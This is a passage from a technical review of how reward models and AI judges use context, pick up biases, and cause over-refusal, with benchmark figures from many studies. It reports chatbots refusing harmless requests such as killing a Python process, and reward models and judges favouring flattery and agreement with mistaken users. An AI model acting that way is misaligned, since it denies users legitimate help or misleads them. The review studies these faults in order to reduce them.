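Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts that stay the same across many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set from the point of view of five invented users, and the reward models received each user's profile as context. UltraRM agreed with 74.6% of the labels on average. Noise in the labels probably explains some of the disagreement, since GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, agreed with only 73.8% of its own labels.

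The profiles also show that a reward model with one ranking for all users favours some users' tastes over others'. Without a profile, a reward model fine-tuned on reversed pairs agreed with 78.0% of the labels for one user but only 31.3% for another. With the profile, agreement for the second user rose to 81.5%.

### Four responses and four requests

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extends the idea from two responses to four. The benchmark has 1,097 instances drawn from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each instance, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four and wrote a new prompt to suit each. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention at a safety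 workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so an instance contains twelve prompts.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same response every time. That response is right for a quarter of the prompts, so the response-only baseline is 25% for picking the best of four. The baseline is 50% for comparisons between two responses.

| Evaluator | Best of four | Two responses | Same ranking for all three wordings |
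|---|---|---|---|
| Any response-only ranking | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 25% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four as a judge | 49.3% | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four as a judge | 46.8% | 67.8% | 10.1% |

Qwen3-235B scored 49.27% at picking one response from four, the highest of the 24 reward models and judges that Zhou and Li tested. Under the same simple model as before, with a baseline of one quarter instead of one half, it followed the prompt in about 32% of cases. Size seems to have helped only a little. The best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 43.8%, although it judged each response separately, while Qwen3-235B ranked them together.

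A few judges scored below 25%, but they did not necessarily prefer the wrong response. Some judges rated each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as an error. Ties are a likely reason that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 9.6% with this method.

The benchmark also compares explicit and implicit rewards when the context changes, which Razin and colleagues did not do. Two of the models come from the same Tulu 3 language model. The explicit one, which has a separate scoring head, picked the best response in 39.3% of cases, and the implicit one, which derives its reward from DPO, did so in 31.1%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the form of the reward affects how well the reward follows context.

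A reward model can score 25% by ranking responses at random or by ranking them without regard to the prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt helps distinguish the two, because a random ranking would rarely stay the same across all three wordings, while a response-only ranking always would. Skywork's ranking changed with the wording in 42% of cases. Not all of these changes are errors, because the prompt determines which response is best but not the order of the other three. A ranking that swaps the third and fourth responses counts as inconsistent even though the top response is the same.

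An AI judge can also change its verdict when its input stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same 500 prompts and answer pairs, using the setting that should minimize randomness. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict of win, tie or loss changed on 21.2% of prompts. A researcher who swaps the prompt once could mistake this noise for sensitivity to context. Explicit reward models are much more repeatable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three of them on different hardware and at different numerical precision, the new scores had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the originals.

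Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and Zhou and Li manually inspected only a random 20% of the instances. Some of the errors may therefore come from prompts that do not clearly favour their intended response, so even a perfect reader might score below 100%. The responses also differ mainly in style, which may matter less to a reward model than substance.

The safety portion doesn't test the choice between refusing and helping, as in the "kill" example. It uses harmless requests that look alarming, but Zhou and Li removed every instance in which a response was a standard refusal. A reward model could therefore do well on this portion by matching an answer's style to the user, even if it would score a refusal above every helpful answer.

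### Contexts that have to be inferred

The gap between criteria and scenarios suggests that context is harder to use when a model must work out its implications. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this by having language models choose between replies, much as an AI judge does. Each of its 1,227 items has a request, a stored user preference, four possible replies and two situations. The preference should guide the choice in only one of the situations. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation the user can afford it, and in the other the user has only enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn.

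To succeed on an item, a model must choose correctly in both situations. A model that ignored the situation would choose the same reply twice and always fail, while random choices would succeed 12.5% of the time. The eight models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 23.6% to 66.4% of items. When the researchers removed the situations, the models applied the preference almost equally often in the two cases, so they had been using the situations. In a separate check, two people agreed in 99.25% of their judgments about when the preference applied.

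Part of the difficulty was recognizing that a true fact about the user might not be relevant. When an instruction explained this, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply based on the preference in 3.6% of the situations where the preference did not apply, down from 11.5%, and GLM-5.3 did so in 8.1%, down from 18.4%. The instruction did not say in which situations the preference applied, so the models still had to judge that themselves.

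Choosing the right reply was also easier than writing one. When the same eight models wrote their own replies, both replies were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the items scored, and the models relied on the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%. When credit was short, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list, but in its own reply it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Writing a good reply is a different task from scoring one, so these results are weaker evidence about reward models. But they show that testing a model on ready-made replies can overestimate how well it will use context when writing its own.

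### Contexts that conflict with quality

A context can also explicitly ask for something that is usually bad. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to Chatbot Arena comparisons saying that the user wanted examples of poor responses, which should be rated higher. Without the instruction, UltraRM agreed with 77.1% of the original human preferences. Following it fully would have meant reversing every ranking, which would have reduced agreement to 22.9%, but agreement fell only to 71.9%. GPT-4 Turbo made most of the required change, with its agreement falling from 72.0% to 39.3%.

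A second instruction asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings, which should have lowered agreement to 50%. UltraRM still agreed with 71.8% of the human preferences, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 49.8%. UltraRM was more responsive on Preference Bench, where the request for poor responses lowered its agreement to 46.7%.

These instructions are a somewhat unfair test of a reward model like UltraRM. They include advice on how to assign ratings, which a language model acting as a judge can follow directly. UltraRM had learned to score responses to users, and may have treated that advice as part of a user's message. But the instructions also called for a low-quality response, which any model that uses the prompt should take into account.

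A judge's own knowledge can have a similar effect. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines AI judges that must mark an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. When the researchers swapped the reference for a different one, judges often relied on their own beliefs instead. This happened much less when the new reference agreed with those beliefs, so the judges could evidently follow the procedure.

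Overall, the tests suggest that reward models and AI judges use context fairly well when it states what matters, less well when they must infer what matters, and worst when the context conflicts with what usually makes a response good. This supports a weaker form of the argument, in which the models still use the context but a general preference for some kinds of response outweighs it. The hypothetical reward model C had this fault, since it preferred the refusal even for the frozen program.

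Thin coverage could explain this pattern, since ordinary preference data contain few cases in which the usually better response should be rejected. The tests do not establish that cause because they examine finished models without varying the training data. The models might instead be unable to infer what a scenario requires. Fine-tuning on reversed pairs and other preference data raised Mistral RM's accuracy on new scenarios from 74.9% to 96.2%, which is evidence against that explanation. But the new scenarios came from the same generation process as the training examples, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of text. On a separate benchmark that uses system prompts as context, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 78.7%.

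## Finding the response features a reward model relies on

Changing the prompt can show that a reward model underuses context, but not which response feature it relies on instead. To find that feature, researchers can retrain the model without some of its data, or keep the prompt fixed and vary the response.

### Leaving pairs out of training

A reward model that ranks a training pair correctly may have learned a general rule that covers the pair, or it may have memorized the label. To tell which, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compare reward models trained with and without the pair. They define its counterfactual memorization as

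average P(correct label), pair in the training data − average P(correct label), pair held out.

If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, a general rule covers the pair. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the general rule ranks the pair wrongly and the reward model has stored it as an exception. The nine harmless contexts in the earlier worked example were such exceptions. A difference near zero can mean that both averages are high or both are low, so Verhoeven and colleagues also examine each average separately.

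They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They split the data by user, so no reward model was tested on a user whose choices it had trained on. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, and a single language model wrote all the responses to any one message.

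The researchers described each response by 84 features, including its length, its politeness and whether it complied with the request. They then trained a small network that took the differences in these features between the chosen and rejected responses and predicted the two averages and the difference between them. Finally, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

Much of the reward models' memorization was of easy pairs. When a user strongly preferred one response, training on the pair made the reward model much more confident, but the strength of the preference made little difference to its performance on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones. In PRISM, the training objective included the strength of each user's preference, which may explain part of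 this result. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward model did not receive that information directly.

The reward models also memorized incidental patterns from how the datasets were built. In PRISM, they favoured responses from the language models that users generally liked, and they did much worse on held-out pairs in which the user had chosen a response from a less popular model. Their input did not identify which model wrote each response, so they must have used differences in the text. In Community Alignment, they had trouble predicting the choices of held-out users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

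On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorize the pairs in which a user had preferred a brief answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the chosen responses in the most heavily memorized pairs were short, and some were a single word.

This combination of a general rule and stored exceptions matches the argument's prediction, although the preference here is for compliance rather than for refusal, as in the "kill" example. The results do not show that context would have explained the exceptions. A contextual rule could have predicted a user's choice of a one-word answer if the user chose it because the prompt asked for one word, but not if the user simply liked short answers or clicked carelessly.

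The experiment was also limited to reward models with about a billion parameters, although a smaller experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. Five held-out runs per pair give a noisy estimate, and the feature contributions are associations, not measured causes.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A list of 84 features can omit the one a reward model relies on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible one-token answer, so they didn't have to choose features. They had ten public reward models score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

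The rankings differed greatly, even between two reward models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma put "love" and "wonder" near the top, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people, such as "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other.

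As a human baseline, the researchers used a website where 12,515 people had made about 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among more than 7,000 items on the site, but 6,591st on average across the reward models. The site's users are not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

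Christian and colleagues suggest that words for these groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. If so, reward models may have learned to penalize the words themselves because the data contained too few neutral and positive uses. Developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm this.

The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Words with negative associations scored higher as answers to "worst", so the reward models did take the question into account. But some answers ranked similarly on both questions. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well on both, and a search for the lowest-scoring short answers, using one of the Gemma models, found "Jews" for both "greatest" and "worst".

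Adding a word's scores on the "best" and "worst" questions roughly measures how highly the reward model scores the word regardless of the question, much like the prompt-free reward described earlier. Subtracting one score from the other measures how much the score depends on the question. A low sum can be correct, since the name of a religious group is a poor answer to both questions. A low score for "Jews" in answer to "Who celebrates Passover?" would be stronger evidence of a context-free penalty.

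Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. All ten reward models showed this pattern on the "best" question, but it remained clear in only two after the researchers controlled for the words' positive and negative associations. On the "worst" question, it remained clear in eight after the same control. The researchers suspect that the preference comes from the language models on which the reward models were built.

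Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inheritance in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists associate with either individual achievement ("success", "skills") or relationships ("love", "friends"). For positively worded questions, reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher, and the relationship words lower, than reward models built on Gemma did. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

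The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

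A context-free preference therefore need not come from the labels. Coverage may still matter, because a preference dataset probably contains few pairs that compare "freedom" with "love", and without such pairs, training is unlikely to change which word the language model already favoured.

### Changing one feature of a response

Most responses that a reward model scores are longer than one word. Researchers can rewrite such a response to change one feature and see how the score changes, but rewriting tends to alter other things too, such as the general polish of the text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so that both would contain the side effects of rewriting.

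The researchers tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair of versions. The researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and of three language models acting as judges.

The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. People preferred the lists about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, because they chose the jargon-filled or vague version much more often than people did.

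The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 40% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates don't guarantee similar choices. The AI judges chose flattery roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

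The Bradley-Terry formula offers a simpler explanation for part of this effect. A 54.4% chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward gap of

log(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18.

Suppose a reward model learned exactly this gap for jargon. Given two responses that differed only in jargon, it would score the one with jargon higher every time, while correctly predicting that only 54.4% of people would prefer it. The share of pairs in which a model favours a feature measures how consistent the preference is, while the size of the gap measures how strong it is. But even a tiny gap can decide which response wins in best-of-N selection.

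The four reward models in that experiment shared a training dataset. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five others, four recent models and an older one called DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school-level maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the verbose correct ones 477.

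DeBERTa chose the correct answer over the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was verbose, while several of the newer models chose it less often when it was verbose. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, but a rule against long answers also ignores context.

Tone also affected the reward models' judgments. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one, although the hesitant one would be less likely to mislead a reader.

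Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer answers that agree with the user. They took questions that each model answered correctly without any suggestion, then added a correct or incorrect suggestion to the user's message. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
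| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |

An ideal reward model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The errors in the second column come from misusing context, since the user's suggestion changed which answer the model preferred. Subtracting a single direction from the hidden representations reduced the length and hesitancy biases, but no such correction removed agreement with mistaken users without causing another problem, such as less agreement with users who were right.

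Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward models favour particular writing styles, using 4,800 responses and ten language models. They measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with the others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. This fits what Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM. But Fein and colleagues did not edit the responses in this test, so some of the correlation may arise because certain language models write better answers.

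Editing a response can only test a feature that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and uses altered responses to filter them. From 50 pairs scored by a Mistral reward model, it identified six suspected shortcuts, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

### Estimating many features at once

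Regression estimates the effects of many features together, using responses that nobody has edited. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. They then fitted

reward = (a constant for the prompt) + (sum over features of β × feature) + error,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and β is the number of points it adds. The constant cancels out of the reward gap, so the regression explains the gap by the features on which the two responses differ.

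The researchers compared a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data with an earlier version trained only on the other data. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training strengthened an intended preference and weakened a superficial one, at least on average.

The trained reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. Some of these labels may have been doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked wrongly, compared with 86% of the pairs that both ranked correctly. The reward model was also small, with 435 million parameters, and some of the feature labels changed when another language model assigned them.

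Regression has trouble separating the effects of features that overlap. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used regression to explain 15,000 human choices from HH-RLHF with 24 features, including explicit and implicit agreement with the user. The estimated effects of these two features were negatively correlated, meaning the data fitted almost as well if one effect was larger and the other smaller, so neither estimate was reliable on its own.

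A sparse autoencoder can find features without a predefined list. It is a network that learns to reconstruct hidden representations from a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that raise or lower the reward most. *SAFER* (2025) uses safety data and ranks features by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected responses.

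The features found this way need not be superficial. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one for structured technical or mathematical reasoning and another for ethical considerations such as privacy, both associated with preferred responses. But according to *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), autoencoders that work on individual tokens tend to find vocabulary, formatting and local grammar, while those that work on whole sequences find broader patterns in the response. A token-level analysis could therefore make a reward model look more dependent on single words than it is.

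*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to preference data rather than to a trained reward model. Its method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, a dataset in which no pair compares a joke with a serious answer has zero coverage of jokes, so its labels cannot show whether annotators like them.

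Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the signal that black-box models achieved in predicting people's choices. Preferences could also reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF and PRISM annotators disliked them.

### Shortcuts and preferences that people hold

A reward model that favours long answers may be correctly predicting what people prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly annotators favour response traits, using positive numbers for traits they prefer.

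| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

People chose longer answers more often in all three datasets, but longer answers may contain more information. Controlled edits help separate the effects of length and information because they can add words without adding information. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's, but the models' preference for jargon did not. However, a match does not rule out annotator bias.

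A preference that people hold on average can still become a shortcut if the reward model applies it where they would not. An average effect cannot reveal this. Suppose reward model A adds 1 point to the longer of two answers, whatever the prompt. Reward model B adds 3 points when the user wants a detailed explanation and subtracts 3 when the user wants one sentence. If two-thirds of the prompts ask for detail, B's average is

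(2/3 × 3) + (1/3 × −3) = 1,

the same as A's. If length differences are equally common for both kinds of prompt, a regression with one coefficient for length would give the same result for both models, although only A ignores context. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, B's average would be zero, and length would seem not to matter at all.

To distinguish the two, the regression needs an interaction term. Let *c* be 1 if the user wants one sentence and 0 otherwise, and write the effect of greater length as

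β + γc.

For A, β is 1 and γ is 0. For B, β is 3 and γ is −6. A nonzero γ shows that context changes the effect, but the change may be too small. In a third reward model with β = 3 and γ = −1, the request for one sentence would only reduce the points added to the longer answer from 3 to 2.

Most of the measurements above are averages of this kind. The regression by Revel and colleagues uses one coefficient per feature across all HH-RLHF prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, lists and jargon on one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, so they did not compare a specialist's request for technical language with a beginner's request for plain words. Comparing scores for the "best" and "worst" thing ever does measure the effect of context, but only for very short answers.

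Reddit users and paid annotators differ in their taste for jokes, so a model of people's preferences also needs an interaction term, but it is unclear from the data what *c* should be. The two groups were different people responding to different material, so either the audience or the type of request could explain the reversal. To test a reward model, one could add the same joke to answers in both settings and compare the change in the reward gap with the change in people's choices.

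## Keyword penalties and over-refusal

A chatbot's refusal to explain how to kill a Python process is consistent with a reward model that penalizes the word "kill". Other faults could produce the same refusal, so over-refusal supports the shortcut argument only to the extent that researchers can rule them out. The best-documented keyword penalty is in toxicity classifiers, an older kind of scorer that estimates how likely a comment is to be abusive.

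### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a proud gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in about 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. This could happen even if every label was correct, because people on those pages often used the word as an insult and seldom used it neutrally.

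A toxicity classifier scores a text without a prompt, so every rule it learns is context-free. Such a rule could still have distinguished an insult from a proud statement, because the two are different texts. But the training data did little to make the classifier use more than the keyword.

To repair the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms to the training data. They tested the new classifier on sentences made by inserting identity terms into fixed templates. The differences in false alarms between terms shrank by more than a quarter, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen harmless text did not help, because the classifier had lacked harmless uses of the affected terms in particular.

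The researchers changed the coverage but kept the type of model fixed, so their result is good causal evidence that sparse coverage can produce a keyword penalty. Christian and colleagues suspect that a similar imbalance leads reward models to give low scores to the names of some groups, but confirming this would require correcting the imbalance in the same way.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

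The standard small test is *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues. Its 250 handwritten safe prompts cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language, and violent verbs with harmless targets. The question about killing a Python process is one of them. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, point out that this question contains the phrase "how to kill a python", so it sounds like it is about a snake until its last word.

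XSTest also includes unsafe prompts with similar wording. Without them, a chatbot could get a perfect score by never refusing. They also expose a trigger-word shortcut, because a rule based only on the shared word must treat a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. A language model wrote them from toxic starting material, and other language models checked that they were harmless. Most studies use a subset of 1,319 hard prompts. Some of these may be borderline enough to justify a refusal, so a perfect score may not be the right target.

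Many studies detect refusals by searching each response for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This is itself a keyword rule, and it may count a helpful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, or an evasive answer without a stock phrase as help. In tests of harmful requests, some studies count any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it is evasive.

Developers also run private tests. Anthropic gives each model sensitive but acceptable requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and reports the share that the model declines. A separate set of harmful requests covers the same areas and languages, so readers can compare how often a model refuses acceptable requests with how often it complies with harmful ones.

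### More safety data, more false refusals

Lambert recalls that the complaints of 2023 centred on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Meta's researchers had measured the problem before release. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, adding increasing shares of about 100,000 safety examples. They then counted false refusals on ordinary prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, which sounded unsafe but were not. One of these asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet.

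| Safety data used | False refusals, ordinary prompts | False refusals, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006% | 15% |
| All | 0.05% | 27% |

False refusals on ordinary prompts became about eight times as common but still affected only one prompt in 2,000. On the borderline set, the model refused about 25 more prompts. Touvron and colleagues reported that the model had trouble with words that often occur in unsafe text, such as "bomb".

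The worked example with small weights predicts this kind of increase. Without the harmless-purpose weight, nine harmful and nine harmless contexts give a shared penalty of −9/19, or −0.47. With 99 harmful contexts and the same nine harmless ones, the penalty is −0.91. Adding safety data therefore strengthens the shared penalty unless the number of harmless look-alikes also increases.

The initial 15% is harder to explain because that version had no safety examples from this set. Its refusals may have come from cautious answers in the helpfulness data. The experiment also measured only the finished chatbot, so it is unclear how much a reward model contributed to the increase.

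### Harmless phrases in harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* explains in more detail how refusals spread in models trained on example answers. Most of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. In one example, a user asks for help creating a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The correct training answer is a refusal, but the request contains harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training on this example makes a refusal more likely after the whole request, without indicating which words call for it. Unless other examples pair the harmless phrases with helpful answers, those phrases become cues for refusal too.

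To extract these cues, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. They then submitted the rewritten request to GPT-4o as a normal request and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o refused. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The resulting triggers are complete harmless requests, so refusing one is an error.

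GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger in three versions, each further from the original. The first kept every element and changed the wording, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses, and measured how often it refused each kind of request.

| Request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Harmless examples included |
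|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| New wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

We can learn little about triggers from the third column, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data perfectly by refusing everything, and this one nearly did. The last column is more informative. That model was trained with a weight of 0.8 on the harmless examples and 0.2 on the harmful ones, and it refused less often as requests moved away from the triggers. But it still refused 45% of the most distant requests, so it had also learned a more general tendency to refuse.

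The paper's remedy is to train on harmless examples built from the triggers. The earlier comparison between 248 of these examples and about 22,000 from Alpaca comes from the test of this remedy. In the table of results for Llama 3, the first four columns of figures show refusals of harmless requests, and the last shows harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Training | General requests (Koala) | School maths | Database queries | OR-Bench, hard | Harmful, not refused (SORRY-Bench) |
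|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Example answers, with Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Example answers, with triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 6.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with triggers | 4.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

Trigger-based data greatly reduced false refusals, but the fine-tuned model still refused more harmless requests than it had before safety training. The data also raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, from 1.4% to 8.0% with example answers and from 8.2% to 25.3% with reinforcement learning.

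The researchers suggest that the remedy works especially well for database queries because words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are alarming in a safety context but routine in a database. That may be true, but it does not explain why the model trained with Alpaca refused 95.8% of school maths problems, few of which contain such words. That model seems to have learned a broader rule, perhaps to refuse any request that did not resemble an Alpaca instruction. Reinforcement learning with the same Alpaca data led to no refusals on maths but 98.5% on the hard part of OR-Bench, which looks much more like a response to alarming wording.

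A further experiment varied how closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones, and the closest matches reduced refusals most. The fine-tuned Llama 3 refused 21.1% of the Koala requests with examples built directly from the triggers, compared with 54.6% with examples built from the second rewrites and 60.3% with examples built from the third.

The results don't show whether sparse coverage has the same effect on a reward model, because even the reinforcement learning runs used a fixed reward rule that checked whether a response was harmful.

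### Separating requests that look alike

Harmless look-alikes may not be enough if a model represents them almost exactly as it represents harmful requests. Lu and colleagues studied this possibility by asking how training on one request changes the answer to another. To a first approximation,

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where *x* is the harmful request in the training data and *x′* is some other request. K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests respond to changes in its weights. The researchers divided K by its value for *x′* with itself. A result of 0.8 would mean that a training step on *x* has roughly 80% as much effect on the answer to *x′* as a step on *x′* itself.

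For 25 harmful and 25 harmless but alarming requests, K was high throughout ordinary safety training, and refusals of the two kinds of request rose together. Even a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms was briefly affected, with the smallest model giving refusal phrases a total probability of about 10% early and midway through training. This fits the earlier evidence that networks learn main effects before interactions, since "refuse more often" is about the simplest main effect possible.

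Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage of contrastive learning before safety training. Contrastive learning moves the model's internal representations of examples from the same group closer together and those from different groups further apart. One group contained the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, and the other contained 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. The researchers applied the training at a middle layer and froze all the later ones. They prove that reducing the similarity at that layer lowers an upper bound on K. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that K itself falls, but their measurements showed that it did fall between harmful requests and their look-alikes.

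After this stage, they fine-tuned the models in the usual way on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The table shows the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered.

| Language model | Ordinary safety training | XSTest prompts added as examples | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

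The models remained about as safe as before. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 95% to 94% for the larger Qwen model and from 93% to 91% for Llama, but rose from 72% to 81% for the smaller Qwen model. The larger models lost some quality, and an AI judge preferred their answers to those of the ordinarily trained models only about 46% of the time. An older method that adjusts the model's internal activity did slightly better on OR-Bench for two of the three models, but produced fewer safe responses.

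The middle column, which matters most for the argument about coverage, shows that adding XSTest prompts to the data as ordinary examples helped one model substantially and the other two not at all. In the worked example, most of the penalty similarly remained when the contextual feature was weak, even though the data contained examples that needed it. Contrastive learning may work by making that feature stronger. The models may also have benefited partly from extra emphasis on the 250 prompts, which made up only about 1% of the examples in ordinary training but half of each balanced batch in the contrastive stage.

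### Refusals in 2026

Leading models now refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' tests. Anthropic published the figures below when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It tested the API without a system prompt, while Claude.ai, its consumer service, has one.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Safe responses to harmful requests, API | Safe responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
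|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
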